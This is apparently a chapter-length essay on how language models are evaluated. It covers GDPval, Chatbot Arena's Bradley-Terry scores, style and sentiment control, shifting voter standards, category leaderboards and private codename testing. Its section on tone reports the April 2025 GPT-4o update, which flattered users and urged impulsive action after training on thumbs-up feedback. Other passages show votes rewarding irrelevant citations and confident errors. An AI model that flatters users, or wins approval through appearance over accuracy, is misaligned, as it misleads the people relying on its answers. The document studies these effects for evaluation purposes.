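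A direct comparison works better when good answers can take many forms. A lawyer can recognise that a memo contains an argument nobody expected, while a rubric written beforehand has no points for it. Experts can also catch unexpected faults. The table with 88 hidden rows would have passed a criterion that covered only whether its figures were right, and recognising the hidden rows as a fault required knowing how such a spreadsheet should work. Rubrics can also push people towards one way of working. The finance professionals reported that following the rubric added to their workload and made them depart from their usual methods.

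The two methods can be combined, as GDPval's graders did if Axios describes their work accurately. Graders use the rubric as a reminder of what to check, but can still notice things it leaves out. Combining the methods doesn't save the experts any time, because they still have to read every answer.

### What the designers concede

GDPval's comparisons were only partly blind, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognises a model, or realises that a machine wrote one of the files, may let that affect the verdict. SciArena's solution of putting all answers into the same plain format would not work for GDPval, because the layout is part of what the client asked for.

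The tasks also exclude physical work and work that depends on talking to other people, specialised company software, private personal data or extensive unwritten knowledge of how things are done. Much of a lawyer's or nurse's day involves such work. A high GDPval score therefore shows that a model can produce certain documents well, but not that it can do the job.

Finally, the model gets one attempt at a clearly described task. Graders considered 89% of the prompts well specified. In real work, much of the difficulty is finding out what the client needs and where the information is. To test this, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these because it struggled to work out the missing context.

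Surge AI built its tax benchmark around this kind of difficulty. Its 50 cases contain 1,789 files, with incomplete instructions and conflicting records, and the agent has to find problems the client hasn't raised. Anna's question about two dates was one of the cases that looked simpler.

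## What crowd votes reward, and how voters change

A tax adviser would notice that the answer about Anna's condo left out a deadline, but an ordinary voter probably wouldn't, and has to judge by visible features such as length, layout, tone and the number of sources. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, suggest that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, although their essay has no voting data of its own. LMArena has argued that human preference is a critical part of evaluating systems made for people to use. That is hard to dispute for a recipe or a birthday poem, but for advice about a lease, it matters how much of a model's score comes from being right and how much from being pleasant to read.

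### Style control

In August 2024 the Chatbot Arena team asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

P(A beats B) = logistic(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

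Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores. Each z is the relative difference between the two answers in one feature, (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count), rescaled so that the features are comparable. Before rescaling, a 20-token difference in length gives 0.02 if the answers have 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words), but 0.33 if they have 40 and 20. Each γ is the weight voters appear to give the corresponding feature.

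The program can separate these weights from the scores because the same model's answer is longer than its opponent's in some battles and shorter in others. If the longer answer tends to win regardless of which model wrote it, the weight on length goes up, and models that usually write long answers lose part of their score.

Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Suppose a model wins 60% of votes against an opponent, and its z for length is typically 1. That win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, or a win rate of 54%, so the model's lead shrinks from 70 rating points to 27.

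Style control moved some models a long way. In these rankings, several models could share a rank:

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-4o (latest)** | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| **Grok-2-mini** | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

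The two small models had owed much of their rank to style, while the top model kept its place.

The four weights are hard to interpret separately, because answers with many lists also tend to be long. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because it then included some of the effect of length. Across all prompts, correcting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 8th, while correcting for length alone moved it only to 14th.

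Style control can also overcorrect. On a reasoning question, a model that works through the problem step by step writes a longer answer and is more likely to get it right. If voters choose that answer because it is right, the formula may still attribute the win to its length. Only an experiment that varied style separately from content could settle this, and LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials.

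The formula can also remove too little, because it adjusts only for features that someone has thought to count. In the tenant's case, it would discount the longer reply for its headings and length, but not for its sympathy or its confident tone in claiming that a sale ends the lease.

### Tone and flattery

In April 2025 the Arena team tried to correct for tone as well, after noticing that newer models wrote more emotionally. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena used a Google model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. When the team controlled for tone, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 model fell. Meta had customised that Llama 4 model for human preference, according to an LMArena statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

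Tone is probably less important than the win rates make it look. Once the formula included length and formatting, no tone had a weight larger than 0.043 in either direction, compared with 0.238 for length, and the weight on emojis was almost zero. Tone can also correlate with quality. LMArena's example of a negative tone is an answer that lectures the user about how they worded a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong, saying that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. A voter could reject that answer just because it is wrong.

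The right tone also depends on the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a model to insult them for fun. A correction that penalised harshness would penalise a model for doing what those users wanted.

None of the five labels directly captures flattery, since a model can tell a user in a calm, neutral tone that their mistaken view is correct. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) cites earlier research in which people prioritized answers that matched their own stance and were less sensitive to errors than advanced AI judges were.

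The best-known example of what this can lead to is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

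Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI chose to follow the users. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later said that launching the update had been the wrong call.

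OpenAI published no figures and had changed several things at once, so the thumbs-up clicks may explain only part of the problem. A thumbs-up also differs from an Arena vote because it rates one answer instead of comparing two. However, OpenAI's usual user tests include side-by-side comparisons, and the tests of this update raised no alarm. Within days of the full release, user feedback and usage data convinced the company that something was wrong. Flattery may therefore be easier to notice over several days than in one sitting, which is a problem for Arena, where most early votes followed a single exchange.

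### Errors and citations

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement between crowd voters and their fact-checkers to errors the voters had missed. Wu and Aji (2023) had tested this more directly in *Style Over Substance* by having crowd workers, experts and AI models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Noticing a wrong date requires some knowledge of the subject, while noticing bad grammar doesn't. Wu and Aji used models from 2023, but the flaws they planted didn't depend on how good the models were.

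A confident tone can make errors harder to spot. According to Petrova and colleagues, a 2024 study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that human ratings give too little weight to factual errors and that assertive wording biases those ratings.

Citations should help an answer win, since voters can click on them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12,652 votes from a section of Chatbot Arena where models search the web and cite what they find. Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, co-wrote the paper. The researchers added the number of citations to the Bradley-Terry formula, as style control does with style features, and found that answers with more citations won more often.

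For about 800 conversations, an automated system then opened the cited pages and had an AI model check each one against the claim it was meant to support:

| Citations in the answer | Weight in voters' choices |
|---|---|
| **Page supports the claim** | 0.29 |
| **Page is irrelevant to the claim** | 0.27 |
| **Page contradicts the claim** | not significant |

Voters gave an irrelevant citation almost as much credit as a supporting one. Some of the irrelevant pages were on a related topic, or differed only subtly from what the answer claimed, so voters would have had to read them closely to notice the mismatch. The weights are also correlations, and answers with more citations usually make more claims, which may be what voters wanted. But if voters had been checking the pages, the weights for irrelevant and supporting citations should have been further apart.

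Other results suggest that voters didn't favor every answer that looked thorough. They preferred longer answers overall, with a weight of 0.334, but the weight fell to 0.156 when they only wanted to look up a fact. They were also slightly less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia. When one user asked about sports news, the winning answer cited a news outlet with more recent information.

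Three experts also judged 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Miroyan and colleagues do not count the other 32% as mistakes, since only the person who wrote the prompt knows what they meant by it. This is a good defence of votes on recommendations or creative writing, but it doesn't explain why a user would want a citation unrelated to the claim.

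Arena publishes its adjustments, including the ones it withdraws. In August 2025 it went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula as the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes on search answers differently and the team wanted to study how. The default ranking then again included any credit voters gave for length alone.

### Who votes

Arena's founders expected mostly hobbyists and researchers to vote, and the prompts are consistent with that. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by topic and found that programming and AI accounted for about 30% of the prompts.

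More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings such as "hi there". The replies were often nearly identical, but users still picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% for all prompts. Jung and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Some voters may really have preferred the friendlier greeting, but that preference is weak evidence of how well a model works. Greetings made up less than 1% of the votes, so their effect on the ranking is probably small.

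HUMAINE, the project behind Petrova and colleagues' paper, recruits its raters instead of relying on volunteers. The authors work for Prolific, which supplies paid research participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that recruited raters are better. They had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models, and weighted the results to match each country's census by age, ethnicity and politics. The public log of Chatbot Arena's early votes doesn't include these details about voters, so nobody can reweight those votes this way.

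Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages, each of which went to both models. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%, and only 2.4% of conversations were requests for technical help. HUMAINE's participants clearly asked for much less programming help than Arena's voters did, though the categories don't exactly match those of Jung and colleagues.

Petrova and colleagues measured how far a model's rank within each group was from its overall rank:

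| Raters grouped by | Average shift in rank, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| **Age** | 2.8 |
| **Politics** | 1.5 |
| **Ethnicity** | 1.3 |

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among British people of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and among older raters in both countries.

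Some of this movement is due to chance. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so small differences in taste or luck could move a model several places. But the researchers collected similar numbers of comparisons for each group, so chance should have affected age, politics and ethnicity about equally. The larger shift for age therefore probably reflects a real difference in preferences. A company with mostly retired customers has good reason not to rely on a ranking by young programmers.

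HUMAINE asked raters which model was better in four specific ways, as well as overall. Among people aged 18 to 34, 32% of comparisons were ties on how well the models did the task and reasoned, but only 9.7% were ties overall. So in at least 22% of comparisons, these raters picked an overall winner despite rating the models equal on task and reasoning. They had fewer ties on communication style, at 17% to 20% of comparisons. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of all comparisons were ties, perhaps because few ordinary conversations test those qualities.

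*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that different groups within LMArena's data often disagree about which of two models is better. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on how many votes each group casts.

An earlier project, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), recruited more widely. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and included samples matched to the UK and US censuses. They talked to 21 models, often about their values or a controversial issue. All of them spoke English, and they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not influence the ratings. This avoided the need for a statistical correction, but the raters never saw a full-length answer.

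Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were to them. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100. But Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings were only weakly correlated with the reasons people later gave for choosing an answer, so a person who says they care about accuracy won't necessarily choose answers on that basis. The researchers suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain the difference.

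### Voters became harder to please

Arena's ranking combines old and new votes, which creates a different problem if the same people's standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for such a change in 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only votes on pairs of models with fixed versions, either because the developer had published a dated version or because anyone could download the model.

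The researchers compared each pair only with itself at other times, so differences in quality between pairs couldn't affect the result. The table shows the average change in percentage points per month:

| Verdict | Average share | May 2023 to August 2024 | 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both are bad** | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| **One answer wins** | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| **Tie** | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
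| **Stronger model's share of decisive votes** | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Voters increasingly rejected both answers, although the models hadn't changed. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

New voters with higher standards explain only part of the increase. Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30 points, although that estimate comes from only 11,642 votes. Voters who arrived later were also stricter from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each additional month. The data identify voters by network address, so two people who share a connection may count as one.

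Harder questions don't fully explain the increase. It was still 1.63 points a month when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and 1.30 points on easy English prompts alone. Companies might also have changed how they ran the models, for example by limiting the length of answers, but the increase was still 1.16 points among models whose answers had stayed about the same length. Changes to the website didn't explain it either. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that there was an increase.

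On average, a model in the August 2024 battles would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of all battles in August 2024, compared with 19.4% in May 2023. The most likely explanation is that people got used to better AI, but the data can't show whether they wanted more from an answer or had become better at finding faults.

Asking voters to compare two answers avoids much of this problem. Suppose a voter would give two answers 6 and 5 out of 10. In 2023 the voter accepts anything above 4 and chooses the first answer. By 2024 the voter expects at least a 7 and rejects both, but still prefers the first. If Arena had collected scores or asked whether each answer was acceptable, an unchanged model would have appeared to get worse, and a new model could have scored lower than a worse, older one.

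The evidence that comparisons stayed stable is weaker for 2023 than for 2024. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months of 2023, when there were few votes and few models, then levelled off by December. In 2024, with far more votes, the share showed no trend, and the margin of error allows for a total change of at most about 2 points in either direction.

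Stricter voters can still narrow the gap between two models' scores without changing their order. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the decisive votes, and the leaderboard counts every "tie" and "both are bad" as half a win for each side, as BigCodeArena does. If 66 of 100 votes are decisive, the stronger model gets 44 + 17 = 61 wins, a lead of about 78 rating points. If 15 of those 66 voters reject both answers instead, only 51 votes are decisive, and the stronger model gets 34 + 24.5 = 58.5 wins, a lead of about 60 points.

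An evaluator who wants to know whether answers are acceptable can keep some unchanged models in the test and measure how verdicts on them change. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 models. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that estimate, which reduced the average increase in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They also suggest asking voters separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable.

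The battles that Arena creates from chats with a single model record only the first of these judgements. Arena says it discards a battle if the user skips the vote, so every vote it counts from these chats names a winner. Users whose standards have risen can't vote "both are bad" in these battles, but they may skip the vote if they dislike both answers, and their dislike then doesn't affect the ranking.

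## Whether an arena ranking predicts quality on a particular task

Suppose that 90% of the votes between models A and B are on everyday prompts and 10% are on legal ones. A wins 55% of the everyday votes but only 35% of the legal ones:

0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 35% = 53%

On Arena's scale, this gives A a lead of about 21 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place on the text leaderboard in early September 2026. But a housing charity that chooses A for that lead gets a model that loses to B on about two in three legal prompts. The overall score correctly shows which model voters prefer on the mix of prompts they happen to send. If more than a quarter of those prompts were legal, B would be ahead.

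The mix can also change, as it did when Arena began counting battles that started as chats with a single model. Such a change can move a model's overall score even if the model and the voters' tastes stay the same.

### How much the gaps vary by topic

Chiang and colleagues measured this early on with two models, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B. They took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers:

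| Topic | GPT-4's win rate |
|---|---|
| **Programming games in Python** | 96.7% |
| **Multi-threading in C and C++** | 86.7% |
| **Database queries** | 73.3% |
| **Writing poetry** | 66.7% |
| **Basic Python** | 65.0% |
| **Wordplay and linguistic analysis** | 58.3% |
| **Planning trips** | 58.3% |
| **Recommending films** | 53.3% |

GPT-4 led by about 585 rating points on game programming and 23 on films. With only 30 prompts per topic, the film result is compatible with a true win rate from about 36% to 70%, so the order of the lower topics is unreliable. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance. The judge was a model closely related to GPT-4 and may have favoured it, but that bias would probably have affected every topic.

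GPT-4 came out ahead on all eight topics, so someone choosing by the overall ranking would still have picked the right model. Jung and colleagues found tasks where this would not be true. They sorted Arena votes from 2025 into 53 categories and compared the model ranking in each with the overall ranking. The Spearman correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and applied engineering, but 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for processing and analysing data. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data work. MiniMax-M1, an open Chinese model, was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30.

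Some of this variation is noise. A small category has fewer votes per model, which lowers its correlation with the overall ranking even if the true order is the same. Jung and colleagues also ranked models by win rate, which depends partly on the opponents each model happened to face. But luck can't plausibly explain a record of 138 to 30 for a model in 19th place.

### Leaderboards for one kind of prompt

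Arena's main remedy is to publish a separate leaderboard for each category. It gives each conversation one category tag, several or none, then applies its usual ranking method to the conversations with a given tag. Each ranking therefore depends on how conversations are tagged. In October 2025, Arena found that its coding category included prompts that only looked like code, such as text with formatting marks, and removed them from the category for both old and new votes.

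Other boards select prompts by difficulty. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a board for prompts that meet most of seven criteria, which Li and colleagues also used to build Arena-Hard. About a third of all prompts now qualify. In November 2025 Arena added an Expert board for the 5.5% of prompts with the greatest depth of reasoning and specificity. It also added eight occupational boards, including one for law and government and another for medicine.

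Narrower boards have wider margins of error because they receive fewer votes. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so a board with 5.5% of the votes has margins about 4.3 times as wide as the overall board's. A model with a margin of ±5 points on the overall board would have about ±21 on the Expert board and ±9 on the Hard one. Published scores follow this pattern. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the Arena boards, lists Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September at 1,494 ± 9 points overall, from 5,125 votes, and 1,537 ± 16 on coding, from 1,456 votes.

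A narrow board can make up for this if its prompts separate models more clearly. Arena's *Studying the Frontier*, which compares general and expert scores for 139 models, recommends the Expert board for telling leading models apart. However, the gaps between models on the Expert board would have to be about four times as large as on the overall board for their order to be equally certain.

Margins of error widen as the topics get finer. Jung and colleagues also divided their votes into 400 topics, averaging about 340 votes each. Each vote involves two of the 53 models, so a typical model has only about 13 votes on a topic.

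A category board selects votes by prompt, not by the voter's expertise. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* refers to the occupations its users come from, but the Expert board selects prompts by their content, and nobody checks voters' credentials. If a tenant's question about a lease counts towards the legal board, the tenant still decides which answer wins.

Lawyers also ask different legal questions than non-lawyers do. In a study of how professionals use language models, Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, classified 50.7% of legal professionals' prompts about law and 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine as highly difficult. A legal leaderboard with many questions from tenants could therefore be a poor guide for a law firm, even if every vote picked the better answer.

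Mathematics is a useful test because the answers can be checked. Jung and colleagues had two AI models mark the answers to 2,143 maths prompts. Only one answer was correct in 23% of cases, and voters chose it 74% of the time. Both were correct in 67% of cases, and voters still picked a winner more than half the time, so even a maths leaderboard partly measures what kind of explanation people prefer. MiniMax-M1 ranked first by maths votes and fourth by accuracy, which suggests that the maths votes were a much better guide to its mathematical ability than its overall rank.

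### Web development and agents

Arena's coding category consists of ordinary chats about code. For web development, Arena collects separate votes on the sites and apps that models build. Since February 2026, it has ranked simple pages separately from larger multi-file apps.

A model's rank can differ sharply between these boards. In early September, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was 22nd overall, 30th in the coding category and sixth in web development. The boards don't include exactly the same models, so the ranks aren't strictly comparable, but the coding category would have been a poor guide for someone choosing a model to build websites.

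The agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, uses the outcomes of work sessions instead of pairwise votes. Arena assigns models to sessions at random and records signals such as whether the user downloads the finished file, complains or has to ask again. Random assignment means no model systematically gets easier users or tasks, so a difference in average results can be attributed to the model. Arena combines the signals into a percentage it calls "net improvement".

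Defining the signals is the hard part. Until September, the score for steerability (how well a model follows corrections) counted only whether a model fixed a mistake straight after the user pointed it out. Models therefore had more chances to score if they made more mistakes, and they got no credit for getting things right the first time. A similar flaw affected the score for using the command line, and many models' scores shifted when Arena corrected it in October. Margins of error don't cover this kind of problem, because more sessions would have narrowed them without correcting the flaw.

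The tasks agents do also vary too much for one ranking. In August, Arena wrote that a single leaderboard based only on performance "is no longer sufficient", and added task categories and costs.

### A ranking for a single prompt

Frick et al., in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, take the idea of categories to its limit. They train a language model to read a prompt and output a Bradley-Terry score for every model on that prompt:

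P(A beats B on prompt x) = logistic(s_A(x) − s_B(x))

The method estimates these scores by learning from votes on many other prompts which features of a prompt favour which models. Most prompts receive only one vote, which is too few to estimate the scores directly. A housing charity could run the method on a few hundred of its own questions and combine the results into a private leaderboard without collecting any votes.

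Frick et al. also built a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the best predicted score. In January 2025 it came first on Chatbot Arena, ahead of the individual models. This is good evidence that the best model depends on the prompt and that the method can predict which one voters will prefer. But the ranking doesn't measure accuracy, because the same kind of voters supplied the training data and judged the result. If tenants usually prefer the friendlier answer about a lease, the router will learn to choose models that give it, whether or not it is accurate.

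The usual margins of error don't apply to a prediction for one prompt. The prediction's reliability depends on how many similar prompts were in the training data, so predictions are probably least reliable in specialised fields where few people have voted. Category leaderboards also have their widest margins of error in those fields.

### Reading the text leaderboard

These are some of the scores that IT之家 listed for early September and IT之家 for the last full week of November 2026:

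| Place | Early September | Late November |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Claude Fable 5: 1,507 ± 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 1,527 ± 10 |
| **2** | Claude Opus 4.6: 1,505 ± 4 | Gemini 4 Argon: 1,520 ± 5 |
| **3** | Claude Fable 5.1: 1,504 ± 11 | Gemini 4 Neon: 1,512 ± 8 |
| **10** | Muse Spark 1.1: 1,492 ± 5 | Claude Opus 4.7: 1,501 ± 4 |
| **First place's expected win rate against tenth** | 52% | 54% |

In September the top three models were indistinguishable. First and tenth place were 15 points apart, with a margin of error of about √(5² + 5²) = 7 points if the two models' errors were independent. The first-place model was therefore almost certainly more popular than the tenth-place one, but voters would have preferred it in only about 52 of 100 battles, a difference too small for most users to notice.

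Scores on the November board were slightly more spread out. Gemini 4 Carbon led Argon by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points on that difference. Its interval overlapped those of the next three models, so it could have ranked anywhere from first to fourth. It would be expected to win about 56% of battles against the model in 30th place.

Carbon also had only 4,255 votes, compared with 84,109 for Claude Opus 4.6 in seventh place. A new model can reach the top partly through luck, and its score then tends to fall as more votes come in. Qwen 3.8 Max entered in fifth place with 1,496 points in early August, according to IT之家. A month later it had 1,480 points and had fallen to 22nd place, partly because of new competitors.

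Models with similar arena scores can differ enormously in price. An undated page from Arena lists Claude Fable 5 at 1,506 points and $40 per million tokens, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a small model from Z.ai, at 1,475 points and $0.21. With that gap in scores, voters would prefer the expensive model in about 54 of 100 battles. The cheaper model may be nearly as good for everyday questions, but a buyer with difficult work would need to know how the two compare on that work, which the overall score doesn't show.

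A rank also doesn't show whether the top model is good enough. AI Engineer (2026) describes an analysis by Gostev of how often voters reject both answers when comparing two of the top 25 models. Calculating that rate for each topic would show a buyer where even the leading models fall short.

### How well the ranking predicts other results at the top

As with automated judges, a high correlation across models of very different strength says little about the leaders, and a simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a model's score on legal work equals its arena score plus a deviation of its own, and these deviations have a standard deviation of 30 points. Across models whose arena scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, the correlation between the two scores is:

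100 / √(100² + 30²) = 0.96

The ten leading models in late November had a standard deviation of only about 8 points. With the same deviations, the correlation among them would be:

8 / √(8² + 30²) = 0.26

An arena ranking could therefore predict quality on a task very well across all models but poorly among the top ten. How poorly depends on how far the models' quality on that task deviates from what the ranking predicts, which varies from task to task.

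The differences between overall and coding rankings are small. IT之家's September tables give both scores for ten models, all within 27 points of each other overall, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.85. Part of that correlation arises because coding votes also count towards the overall score. Still, at least for coding, the overall ranking is informative even near the top.

In web development the deviations are much larger. Four models were in the top ten on both boards in late November:

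| Model | Text score | Web development score |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | 1,527 | 1,769 |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | 1,512 | 1,765 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 1,507 | 1,820 |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 1,502 | 1,822 |

Scores from different boards aren't on a common scale, so only the gaps within each column are meaningful. Voters would prefer Carbon to Fable 5.2 in about 54 of 100 text battles, but would prefer Fable 5.2 in about 58 of 100 web development battles. Both gaps are larger than their margins of error, although the Claude models ran at different effort settings on the two boards. OpenAI had no models in the text top ten and four in the web top ten. Fable 5.2 also led the agent board by more than 8 percentage points.

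All of these boards use the behaviour of Arena's own users. No published study seems to correlate arena scores with expert judgement across only the leading models of 2026, so the evidence is limited to scattered comparisons between individual pairs of models. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a Japanese bank's reprint of the list, ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first on 8 April, Gemini 3.1 Pro third and GPT-5.4 sixth. Yet GPT-5.4 did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on GDPval, and had a higher average than Claude Opus 4.6 on the FrontierFinance tasks that people graded.

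In both comparisons, the model with the lower Arena rank did better on professional work. But both results have the weaknesses already described, and MUFG lists only ranks, so the gaps in Arena score may have been tiny. Two cases are also too few to establish a correlation. Still, they suggest that a lead of a few places on the text leaderboard is a weak reason to choose one model over another for office work.

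Tests with fixed answers don't settle the order of close models either. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, puts Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of Opus 4.6 by 156.3 to 155.6, while Arena's September scores put Opus 4.6 ahead by 3 points. Both differences are well within the margins of error. For agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks differ substantially from evaluation by real users. A low correlation between an arena ranking and such a benchmark may therefore be partly due to the benchmark.

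### Comparing an old version with a new one

Many companies have to decide whether to replace a model with its successor. In early September, Claude Fable 5 had 1,507 points on the text board and Fable 5.1 had 1,504, so the new version looked like no improvement. On the web development board in the same week, Fable 5.1 led Fable 5 by 133 points, an expected win rate of 68%. Some of that lead may be due to effort settings, since Fable 5.1 was running at its maximum. But a company that builds websites would have missed the difference if it had checked only the text board.

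Even on a single leaderboard, a model's Bradley-Terry score can give the wrong odds against a closely related model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues tested this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), using 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. Results against other models implied that Llama 3 70B should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of votes, excluding ties. In 7,797 direct votes, it won 64.7%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 105 points instead of 73.

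An old idea from the theory of choice could explain this. When two options are very different, such as a terse answer and a chatty one, the votes are mixed because people's tastes differ. Two near-copies share most of their features, so people compare them on the few details that differ. If one is better on those details, most people will choose it.

Bakshi and colleagues measured the effect by adding a multiplier k to the formula:

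P(A beats B) = logistic(k × (s_A − s_B))

For unrelated models k is 1. A higher value means that votes are more lopsided than the scores imply:

| Relation between the models | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Versions of one model** | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| **Sizes of one generation, such as Llama 3 70B and 8B** | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| **Other models from the same company** | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

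With k at 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. Voters also called a tie more often between versions of the same model (44% of comparisons) than between unrelated models (35%), so the larger gap appears only among voters who had a preference.

The effect persisted when the researchers used only English prompts, removed duplicates or allowed scores to change from week to week. Models being launched together doesn't fully explain it, since unrelated models released within two weeks of each other had a k of 0.99. The treatment of ties matters more, as the multiplier for versions falls to 1.19 when a tie counts as half a win for each side. Votes on newer models from 2025 were consistent with the effect, with a multiplier of 1.24 for versions, but there were too few votes to establish it for each relation separately.

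The cause of the effect is less certain. Models whose answers had similar wording tended to have more lopsided results, which fits the near-copy explanation. But individual voters may also differ in how much they care about features that related models share, and Arena's data can't separate these explanations.

Correcting for relationships between models barely changes the leaderboard. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and the correction moved scores by an average of 2.2 points and never by more than 8. No pair of related models swapped places. The correction wouldn't change which version ranks higher, only by how much, which matters if the new version costs more.

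A company can avoid the problem by comparing the two versions directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other models had an error of 2.5 points no matter how many votes were collected, so direct votes become more accurate at roughly 375 votes. The company can also collect direct votes on its own prompts, which no public leaderboard does.

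## How private testing and small numbers of votes affect the ranking

A company that compares several versions of its own model usually releases the one that did best. Developers can do this on Arena by entering unreleased versions under codenames. The versions they drop never appear on the leaderboard, so a reader can't tell whether the developer tested one version or thirty.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) argues mainly that private testing distorts Arena's ranking. The study combined data on about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers, including Singh and Nan, worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its competitors. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard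 Illusion' Writeup*.

### Testing under codenames

To find private models, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. The researchers attributed 27 models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard.

These counts are approximate because some attributions rest on one or two model replies, and models can misstate who made them. Arena's own experimental routers, for example, identified themselves as ChatGPT. But LMArena didn't dispute the figure of 27 in its response.

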